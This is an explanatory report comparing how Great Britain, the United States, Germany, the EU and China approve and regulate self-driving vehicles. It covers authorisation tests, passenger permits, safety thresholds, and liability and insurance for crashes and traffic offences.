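# How the UK regulates self-driving vehicles, compared with the US, Germany, the EU and China

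## What each jurisdiction regulates and how far its law is in force

A self-driving vehicle controls its own motion without a person watching the road so they can intervene immediately. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and a few manufacturers have sold private cars that can drive themselves in slow motorway traffic. Under most road law, a human driver holds the licence, pays the speeding fines, and is the first person whose conduct is examined after a crash. Governments that want self-driving vehicles on their roads therefore have to decide who may approve them, who is responsible for how they drive, and who can take them off the road.

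Britain passed a single statute for self-driving vehicles, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but much of it is not yet in force. The United States, Germany, the European Union and China have mostly added to existing laws, and they divide regulation between different levels of government.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

The rules in all five jurisdictions depend on the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving. A driver-assistance system steers or brakes while a human keeps watching and remains the driver, even if that human has little to do. Tesla's most advanced system in Europe is an example. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reported that the company has renamed Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Tesla Assisted Driving, and that a revised United Nations rule on driver assistance could make approval possible in the EU and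 the UK.

Engineers use a finer scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the standards body SAE International. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes how the human's duties change from level to level. At Level 2, the car combines functions such as lane centring and adaptive cruise control, and the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain places or traffic conditions, but the human must take over when the car reaches the limits of what it can handle. The usual example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in December 2021 for slow motorway traffic. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no human within its permitted area and conditions. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis at this level. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere, but nobody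 sells one.

The British Act uses its own definitions instead of these levels. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than a person, controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Ministers must then classify each self-driving feature as "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". Only the first kind needs a person in position to drive, who is not driving while the feature is engaged. A Level 3 system is user-in-charge. A Level 4 system could be either, since a car might drive itself for a whole motorway journey but still need its owner to drive on the streets at each end.

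A car therefore doesn't count as travelling autonomously under the Act when a trained employee sits in the front seat to watch the road, even if its software is the same. American regulators have drafted a rule that makes the same distinction. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes optional cyan lamps that would come on only when nobody is expected to watch the road.

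### Three bodies of law, and two ways to approve a car

Self-driving vehicles fall under three bodies of law that used to be largely separate. Vehicle standards govern how manufacturers build a car, including its brakes, lamps, mirrors and crash protection. Traffic law governs how people use it on the road, including who may drive and what counts as an offence. Compensation law determines who pays for injury and damage, and what insurance an owner must hold. Once software does the driving, a traffic law question such as whether the driver stops at red lights also becomes a question about the vehicle.

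The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Britain and Germany but not the United States, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats that requirement as met when the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on its operation. Countries bound by the convention therefore need both technical rules and laws on operation before a car can lawfully travel without a driver.

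Type approval, one of two basic methods of applying vehicle standards, requires a regulator to check a design before vehicles are sold. The manufacturer submits the design, an approval authority has it tested against written rules, and the resulting certificate covers every vehicle built to that design. Britain and the EU both use type approval, and both draw many of their technical rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose regulations allow one country to accept another's certificates. In China, too, the industry ministry must approve a model before manufacturers can sell it.

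The United States uses self-certification. Owens explained the method in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* while he led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA writes performance standards, and manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet them and need no federal permit before sale. The standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. The rest falls under a general rule that a vehicle may not present an unreasonable risk to safety, which NHTSA enforces after sale by investigating defects and requiring recalls.

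The US has no federal standard yet for how well software drives, so a company needs no federal certificate to fit a self-driving system to an otherwise conventional car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Under type approval, the lack of a rule tends to have the opposite effect, because the authority can't issue an ordinary certificate without a standard to test the system against.

### Great Britain

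In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform, to review the law on automated vehicles. After three rounds of consultation, they published a joint report in January 2022 with 75 recommendations. The 2024 Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, adopted the main structure they proposed, including a national authorisation scheme and a requirement that a company be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives.

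Central government controls nearly all of the UK's regulation of self-driving vehicles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the safety standard is a "reserved matter", meaning that ministers in London are responsible for it, not the Scottish or Welsh governments. The standard applies in England, Scotland and Wales, according to Lightwood (2026) in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Northern Ireland has its own road traffic legislation, so the Act creates a scheme largely for Great Britain. Local bodies have a say over passenger services. Transport for London, for instance, must consent before the government can permit one in the capital.

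Most of Part 5 of the Act took effect on 15 May 2026, together with regulations on permits for automated passenger services (taxi-like and bus-like services). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's survey from July, describes these as the first significant parts of the regime to come into force. A week later the government opened applications for a pilot scheme so that operators could start before the rest of the Act was ready. From 7 January 2027, advertising rules will allow sellers to describe a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" only if the government has formally recognised it as able to drive itself.

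As of December 2026, Britain has a working permit scheme for passenger services but has authorised no vehicles under the 2024 Act. Section 2 of the Act prevents the Secretary of State for Transport from authorising any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. The government consulted on a draft until September 2026, and Lightwood said the final text would go to Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

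An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, fills part of the gap on compensation. Its insurance provisions have been in force since April 2021 and cover vehicles that the Secretary of State lists as capable of driving themselves.

### The United States

In the US, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate its use. NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II*, a fact sheet on a 2016 federal policy, assigns safety standards for new vehicles to the federal government and leaves registration, traffic law, insurance and liability to the states. The Department of Transportation kept this division in the national strategy it published on 3 September 2026. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that federal and state responsibilities now overlap more often, because a traffic violation by a self-driving car may also be evidence of a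 safety defect.

The US national AV strategy is not binding. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles, but work on them has barely begun. According to Fischer, NHTSA is preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which comes before a draft rule. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website describes a project that would ask the public how to assess driving performance.

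The Congressional Research Service found that, as of July 2026, Congress had passed no law that explicitly addressed safety standards for automated vehicles, although members had introduced bills in several sessions. The latest, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would override state and local bans on deploying self-driving passenger vehicles. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written that summer, a House committee left the act out of the main transport bill, and it is unlikely to pass in the current session.

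US rules on whether a driverless car may use the road vary by place. The Eno Center for Transportation reported that autonomous vehicles could not operate in Washington, DC, without a driver, though the city council was considering a bill to change that. California has the most detailed scheme. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted revised regulations on 28 April 2026. Some provisions applied immediately and others would follow over the following months, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies that want to run robotaxis must also meet separate requirements set by the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules do not change, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. The Teamsters union has sued the DMV over its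 decision to allow driverless trucks.

### Germany and the European Union

German and EU law are layers of one system. The EU makes the common rules for vehicles, and each member state makes the traffic law that governs their use.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 provides the general framework for vehicle type approval, under which an authority in one member state approves a design and the others must accept the certificate. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation, brought automation into that framework from July 2022. It distinguishes an "automated vehicle" (roughly Level 3), in which a driver may still have to intervene, from a "fully automated vehicle" (roughly Level 4), which moves without any driver supervision. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, of August 2022, added the technical rules for approving fully automated driving systems, at first only for vehicles built in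 small series. CMS describes this as a product-safety approach that fits automated driving into existing vehicle approval instead of creating a separate code for it.

None of this entitles a vehicle to drive itself on a particular street. The 2022 regulation leaves member states free to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate in traffic, and does not oblige them to designate any area for these vehicles. Germany has gone further than most member states, amending its federal Road Traffic Act twice. The June 2017 amendment lets the driver of an automated car turn away from the traffic while the system is engaged, provided the driver stays alert enough to take over when the system signals. The July 2021 amendment allows vehicles that need no driver to operate in defined areas, overseen by a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely. A federal ordinance added the detailed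 procedure in 2022, and both amendments and the ordinance are in force.

In Germany, the federal parliament legislates on both traffic and compensation, while authorities designated by the states approve most of the areas in which driverless vehicles may run. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues EU type approvals and also grants the national operating permits that the 2021 amendment created before the EU had its own technical rules. An EU type approval can establish that a vehicle is fit for sale, but the operator still needs an approved area under German law.

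Compensation is also mainly a matter of national law, within some common EU rules. The newest of these is a revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### China

China's national government controls vehicle admission, traffic law and the basic rules on compensation, but it has let cities act first on driverless services. The national Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2003 and assumes a human driver. In 2021 the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees traffic policing, published a proposed revision with an article on automated driving.

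China's national ministries have regulated self-driving vehicles through pilots. Three ministries issued rules in 2021 that cover road tests and demonstration services. In November 2023 four ministries, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced a further pilot for production-ready Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Once a model is approved as a product, it can run on designated roads. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand, in December 2025.

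In China, city regulations cover much of what a national statute would otherwise contain. Shenzhen's took effect in August 2022, Wuhan's in March 2025 and Beijing's in April 2025. They are binding law, but only within each city. Shenzhen has more freedom than most cities because, as a special economic zone, it may adapt national legislation to local needs. An operator that expands to another Chinese city can therefore face a new set of rules, much as it would in another US state.

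### Where driverless services run

Driverless services open to the public are concentrated in the countries that let states or cities go ahead with them. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found fully autonomous passenger services in several American and Chinese cities and none yet launched in Europe. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by early September. The following month, the company began adding nearly 250 square miles to its coverage in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

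Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first commercial robotaxi service in September, with a person still behind the wheel (BNN Bloomberg, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Germany has had a law for driverless operation since 2021, but Waymo plans to start there with mapping and with tests that have specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Germany's early law has evidently not been enough to bring the large robotaxi fleets to Europe.

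| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Authority | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorisation scheme | Secretary of State for Transport | Enacted; not yet usable; full implementation planned for second half of 2027 |
| Great Britain | Passenger service permit regulations 2026 | Secretary of State, with local consent | In force since 15 May 2026 |
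| US, federal | Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards | NHTSA | In force; no standard yet for driving competence |
| US, California | DMV regulations of April 2026 | DMV; Public Utilities Commission rules also apply to robotaxis | Adopted; some provisions immediate, others phased in |
| EU | Regulations 2018/858, 2019/2144 and 2022/1426 | EU makes the rules; national authorities approve vehicles | In force |
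| Germany | Road Traffic Act amendments of 2017 and 2021 | Federal Motor Transport Authority; state authorities for most operating areas | In force |
| China, national | Pilot notice of November 2023 | Four ministries | Pilot; first Level 3 models admitted December 2025 |
| China, cities | Regulations in Shenzhen, Wuhan and Beijing | City authorities | In force since 2022 (Shenzhen) and 2025 (Wuhan, Beijing) |

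## Who decides that a vehicle may drive itself, and by what test

A company that wanted to run taxis with nobody at the wheel in London, San Francisco, Hamburg and a Chinese pilot city would need the approvals below, roughly in this order.

| Step | London (pilot route) | San Francisco | Hamburg | Chinese pilot city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle approval and registration | Manufacturer's self-certification, or a federal exemption | Federal operating permit, or EU type approval | Track tests, then a permit for road tests with a safety driver |
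| 2 | Special order exempting the car from rules that assume a driver | State permit to test with a safety driver | State approval of the operating area | Permit to carry passengers in a demonstration |
| 3 | Government listing as able to drive itself | State permit to test without a driver | Vehicle registration | Permission to remove the safety driver |
| 4 | Transport for London's consent | State deployment permit | Passenger transport licence | Permission to run a commercial service |
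| 5 | National passenger permit | Public Utilities Commission passenger permit | | |

### The British self-driving test

The UK Parliament set out the self-driving test in the first four sections of the 2024 Act. The company must have designed or adapted the vehicle to travel autonomously using one of its features, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The Act doesn't quantify either standard or require that a vehicle never break a traffic rule.

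Ministers apply the test to particular places and circumstances. A taxi might pass for central London in dry weather but fail for motorways or snow. The authorisation must specify the self-driving feature, how it switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test. It can cover one vehicle or every vehicle of a type.

The statement of safety principles is meant to set out how safe a self-driving vehicle has to be, and it must be in place before the first authorisation. Its aims under the Act are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. Parliament must approve the first version, but revisions get less scrutiny because they take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

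The Act would let ministers set a higher standard than the careful and competent driver, but in the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), they proposed not to. The department argued that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure, and that a stricter British rule would add to the requirements of the planned UN regulation and so delay deployment. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. The department replied that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

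That reply is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty. Police and insurers record crashes by drivers in general, and nobody publishes a crash rate for the careful and competent ones. The department's draft therefore describes how such a driver behaves. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
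4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory where they will operate.

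Much of this resembles what a driving examiner looks for because the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the type-approval body, to adapt the examiners' framework for software. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

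The tenth principle, which could matter most to an American company, is that any comparison with human drivers should use comparable locations and a sufficiently representative set of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A good record against the average driver in Phoenix would help an application but wouldn't be enough by itself.

### How a driverless taxi can start in London now

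Until the authorisation scheme opens, the company must use the pilot scheme, which combines older powers with the new passenger permit. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, calls the pathway "multi-layered".

The car first needs ordinary vehicle approval and registration. According to the Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a vehicle with no driver's seat or manual controls is unlikely to qualify, because the government hasn't yet adapted the approval rules to such designs.

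The company next needs a vehicle special order, by which ministers exempt a vehicle from rules it can't meet. The department gives the example of a 1986 regulation against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. To get the exemption, the company must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The pilot scheme therefore already applies this standard as an administrative requirement, though Parliament has yet to vote on it.

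To assess the driving, the VCA audits the company's processes for managing safety and examines the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It then runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation to check the company's evidence. If the application succeeds, the VCA issues the order and recommends that the Secretary of State list the vehicle under the 2018 Act as capable of safely driving itself.

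### The passenger permit and local consent

To sell rides in its self-driving car, the company can apply for an automated passenger services permit, which replaces taxi, private hire and bus licensing for the service it covers. The DVSA, acting for the Secretary of State, decides applications for taxi-like services in England and bus-like services across Great Britain. Scottish and Welsh ministers decide on taxi-like services in their own countries. Permits can last up to five years, though the first ones will run for only 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026).

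For a taxi-like service, every taxi licensing authority in the proposed area must consent. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL). Under the procedure, which the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) explains for local authorities, TfL can block an application but has little other power over it. TfL has six weeks from the DVSA's formal request to consent or refuse. If it does not reply in that time, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the Act provides no specific appeal against it.

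The Act sets no criteria for consent. TfL may consider congestion, cars driving around empty, the size of the fleet or access for disabled passengers, but it has no duty to assess whether the car can drive itself, because the national agencies are responsible for that. Any negotiation over the service has to happen before the formal request arrives. The DVSA must also consult traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect, but they have no veto.

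### London's first service, and the argument over who should license it

Uber and Wayve avoided this process when they began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

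No company appears to have obtained a driverless permit since. In mid-October, Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, reported that none of the three prospective London operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Lyft's Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu) had formally applied. The Uber and Wayve rides still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The permit route had been open since May, so the law can't be the only cause of the delay. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, also pointed to technical problems, infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall.

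The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to transfer the permit power to TfL, which already licenses London's taxis and private hire cars. TfL would issue and withdraw permits and cap fleet sizes once the full Act takes effect. At present, TfL gets one chance to influence a service. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", Wright reported. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has also been lobbying for more powers.

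The government had already answered in June, when the committee asked why TfL was only a consenting authority. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026), a deputy director at the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, replied that the Law Commissions had recommended national permits for consistency and expertise. Existing licence categories also fit driverless cars badly, because the difference between a car club and a minicab disappears when a hired car can drive itself to the customer's destination. The department had no plans to change the roles, though it would keep them under review.

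The department's safety argument is weaker than it looks. The VCA would assess the driving to one national standard whoever issued the passenger permit, so letting TfL issue that permit need not create a separate London safety test. Consistency matters more for the business side, because an operator crossing council boundaries could face a different licence in each area. The committee has the better case on fleet size and congestion, because these change after launch, when TfL has already made its only decision. Even a full permit power would not cover driverless shopping and food deliveries, which companies could run without TfL's approval, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

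### San Francisco: federal exemptions and state permits

In San Francisco, a company that adapts a conventional car can rely on self-certification, and no federal agency has to decide how well the software drives. Waymo put its converted Jaguars on the road this way.

A purpose-built taxi with no manual controls is harder to put on the road, because several federal standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. Its maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption, usually by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest. Exemptions on this ground last up to two years at a time and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, received the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in 2020. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Amazon's Zoox a narrower exemption, limited to research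 and demonstration, for a taxi with no steering wheel.

NHTSA is also trying to reduce the need for exemptions. The federal braking standard for cars assumes that a driver brakes by foot, and in June 2026 the agency proposed changing the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles without human controls. The proposal covers only equipment and has no effect until NHTSA issues a final rule. A planned rule on driving performance (RIN 2127-AM99 on the federal agenda) would address the software, but NHTSA has not yet drafted it.

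The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which is still a bill, would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

California therefore makes the decision that the federal government leaves open. A company needs three permits from the DMV: one to test with a safety driver, one to test without one, and one to deploy the vehicles to the public. Under the revised rules of April 2026, a company with light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage before moving to the next stage. Heavy trucks, which the DMV previously excluded, must complete 500,000 miles. At each stage the company certifies that the vehicle can handle its operating conditions and obey traffic law, and the DMV reviews the application.

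The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers. It issues separate pilot and deployment permits, each with a version for cars with a driver and one for cars without, and a company needs a deployment permit to charge fares. San Francisco has no veto like TfL's. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its then rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, over the objections of local transport and fire officials. Jeff Tumlin, who ran the city's transport agency when the services arrived, later questioned the operators' safety claims in evidence to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

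### Hamburg: one approval for the car, another for the streets

German law separates approval of the vehicle from approval of the place where it drives more clearly than British law does. To get the federal operating permit, a vehicle must be able to do all the driving in its area without a person, follow the traffic rules, and stop itself safely when it can't continue. When a crash is unavoidable, the statute requires the system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it from weighing one person against another by personal characteristics.

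The authority designated by the state then decides whether the vehicle can operate safely on those particular roads. Hamburg is both a city and a federal state, so the local government the company deals with has the power to approve operation on its streets. Finally, the company registers the vehicles and obtains a licence under the Passenger Transport Act, as any commercial passenger service must. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has tested self-driving electric vans in the city with safety drivers aboard.

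The company can use an EU type approval under Regulation 2022/1426 instead of the federal operating permit. The regulation's original small-series limit was 1,500 cars of each type a year, which is enough for a city taxi fleet but not for a mass-market car. In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the European Commission promised to widen the regulation's scope, starting with automated parking.

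The UN regulation on automated driving systems could eventually give Britain and Germany a common technical test. The regulation combines performance requirements with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, as does the British pilot assessment, which borrows from it. The Department for Transport said in June 2026 that it expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

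### A Chinese pilot city: permits in stages

In China, the company would usually seek approval from the city first. Under the national trial rules of 2021, it tests its vehicles on a closed track, then applies to test them on designated roads with a safety driver and temporary number plates. Before it can carry passengers in a demonstration, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing on the proposed roads without causing a crash. City authorities decide when it may remove the safety driver and when it may charge fares.

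These distances are much shorter than California's 50,000 miles. China relies more on the stages themselves, since officials can keep a company in a small district, watch what happens, and then let it expand. Transport ministry guidance from 2023 also lets fully automated taxis use remote safety staff if the city agrees, with at least one person for every three vehicles.

In China's national product-access pilot, a carmaker applies together with a company that will operate the vehicles, and the host city takes part. The industry ministry has the model tested before deciding whether to admit it. In June 2024 the ministries selected nine such groups. Admission matters because a city test permit doesn't allow a manufacturer to sell the vehicle as an ordinary product. The industry ministry has also drafted a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, which would set the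 same technical minimum in every city.

### Comparing the thresholds

Most of these tests are qualitative standards, such as "acceptably safe", "competent and careful" or "free from unreasonable risk". Regulation 2022/1426 also gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) for bringing a system to market, but lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them.

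Britain's current roads provide a comparison. About 1,600 people die on them each year, over roughly 330 billion vehicle-miles. At an assumed average speed of 25 mph:

- 1,600 ÷ 330 billion = about 4.8 deaths per billion vehicle-miles
- 4.8 per billion × 25 miles per hour = about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The EU's indicative figure is therefore close to the average for British drivers. At an average speed of 20 mph the two rates would be almost equal, and at 30 mph the British rate would be nearly 50% higher. Because the British average includes drunk and distracted drivers, the careful and competent standard is, on paper, stricter than the EU figure. The comparison is rough, because the British total combines motorways with city streets and includes motorcyclists, who face far higher risks than people in cars.

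No company could show before launch, through road testing alone, that it meets such a figure. Even with no deaths, it would need to drive for about 30 million hours to be 95% confident that its true rate was below one death per 10 million hours. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles. Fifteen cars each covering 100 miles a day would take more than 1,300 years.

Waymo's large fleet has driven far enough for its rate of serious-injury crashes to be usefully compared with that of human drivers. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison over that distance. At the average British rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.3 deaths, so even zero deaths would be very weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles cause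 fewer.

The department gave similar reasons for leaving a numerical target out of its draft. It said British pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and collision figures will arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. A target of deaths per hour can still help engineers decide how rare a brake or sensor failure must be. When they use simulation to estimate whether the whole car meets the target, the result depends on how well they have modelled pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers.

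## Who is liable for a crash or a traffic offence

When a human driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the police prosecute the driver, and the driver's insurer compensates the cyclist and usually bears the cost. With a self-driving car, these consequences can fall on several parties. An insurer might pay the cyclist and then recover its money from the supplier of a faulty sensor, while a regulator might penalise the company responsible for the software. "Liable" can therefore describe whoever compensates the victim, commits the offence or bears the final cost.

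### Who takes over the driver's duties

Britain's 2024 Act creates three new roles. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and it answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. On journeys with nobody ready to drive, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must detect and deal with problems, such as a breakdown or a passenger in difficulty. One company may hold both roles. If the vehicle needs somebody in position to drive, that person is the user-in-charge.

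Germany relies more on existing roles. The keeper of a driverless vehicle, who controls it and runs it at their own expense, must maintain it and arrange its technical supervision. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks and protect it against hacking. The technical supervisor must be human, but doesn't have to watch every journey continuously. In a Level 3 car, the person who switches on the system is still legally the driver while the car steers itself.

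California's vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Shenzhen's regulations hold the driver responsible if there is one, and otherwise the vehicle's owner or manager.

### What a British user-in-charge can and can't be prosecuted for

Sections 46 to 49 of the UK Act set out the user's immunity and will take effect with the authorisation scheme. A user-in-charge commits no offence, including dangerous or careless driving, arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car hands back control when a collision is already unavoidable, the user remains immune provided they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

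The immunity has four exceptions:

- The car has issued a proper transition demand and the time for taking over has run out.
- The user has voluntarily left the car parked or stopped somewhere unlawful.
- The car has entered a toll road or charging zone and nobody has paid.
- Somebody has deliberately tampered with the car so that it drives itself outside its approved places or circumstances, and the user did this or knew about it.

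For other purposes, section 49 treats the user as the driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) list the user's remaining duties, including insuring the car, keeping it roadworthy, securing its load and making sure children wear seatbelts. The user must be qualified and fit to drive, stay awake in the driving seat and not use a mobile phone. A user who climbs into the back still has these duties while the feature remains engaged, unless somebody else takes over.

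The Act also creates offences for misusing self-driving cars. A user who sets off in a car in an obviously dangerous state faces up to two years in prison, or life if the car kills somebody. The same maximum sentences apply to using a vehicle with nobody in position to drive, unless an authorised feature is engaged throughout and a licensed operator oversees the journey. A person has a defence if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that these conditions weren't met.

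A user who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. Most users could prove this only with the car's records, which the company may control.

### When the car asks the user to take over

A transition demand gives the user-in-charge a set time to take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time, give another warning at the end, and respond safely if the user still hasn't taken control.

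The Act doesn't fix the length of the transition period. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a Department for Transport call for evidence, uses the UN rule for automated lane keeping as a benchmark. That rule gives the user at least 10 seconds to take over before the car must bring itself to a safe stop. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 metres in 10 seconds. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems sets no minimum and would let manufacturers justify their own figure.

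### British insurers pay first

The insurance provisions of the 2018 Act deal only with compensation. If an insured, listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the resulting injury or damage. The victim has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but not that the manufacturer was careless or the software was defective.

The insurer must also compensate an injured person in the driving seat, which ordinary compulsory motor insurance doesn't do for a driver at fault. The Act excludes damage to the car itself and caps the insurer's liability for other people's property. A victim who was partly to blame receives less. The person in charge receives nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate.

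An insurer can refuse to compensate an insured person for their own losses if the accident resulted directly from their failure to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The policy can make the same exception for prohibited software changes. In either case, the insurer still compensates an uninsured pedestrian and can then recover the money from the person at fault to the extent that the policy allows.

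Under section 5, anyone else who is liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer once the insurer has settled the claim. The insurer can pursue another driver for negligence, or the manufacturer for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Because the right to recover depends on this older law, an insurer that can't establish a manufacturer's liability under it bears the loss itself.

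Insurers also need to know whether the car was driving itself. If it wasn't, the policyholder may pay an excess and lose a no-claims discount, and a driver at fault usually can't claim for their own injuries. The Law Commissions recommended that companies keep the relevant data for 39 months, to cover the three years allowed for an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the records. The government accepts their recommendation that companies should have to share data with insurers where a claim requires it, but the Act doesn't impose that duty.

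A managing director quoted in Insurance Times (2025) said it wasn't possible to fully work out how self-driving insurance would operate until detailed legislation was in place.

### Pilot vehicles before the first authorisation

The 2018 Act covers British pilot vehicles once the Secretary of State lists them as capable of safely driving themselves. The Department for Transport requires a pilot operator's policy to cover third-party claims and the insurer's liability under section 2 of that Act. A pedestrian hit by a listed driverless taxi can therefore claim from the insurer now, even though ministers can't authorise vehicles until the statement of safety principles takes effect. Authorisation will replace the list when the 2024 Act is fully in force.

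Traffic offences are a bigger problem during the pilots. Many existing offences, such as running a red light, require a person to be driving, and a pilot vehicle has no safety driver. The operator could lose its special order for breaching the conditions, but it is unclear whom the police could prosecute for the offence.

This gap does not arise when a human is at the wheel, as in the cars that Uber and Wayve run in London. Under current British law, that person counts as the driver even when the vehicle is performing an automated driving function, according to Reeds Solicitors' *Driverless Cars and the Future of Criminal Liability*.

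### German keepers and European manufacturers

German law already made the keeper strictly liable for harm a vehicle causes in operation, so Germany didn't need to create a new liability for insurers. The main exception is force majeure, which doesn't include a software fault. The keeper must hold liability insurance, and the victim can claim from the insurer directly. For driverless vehicles, the policy must also cover the technical supervisor.

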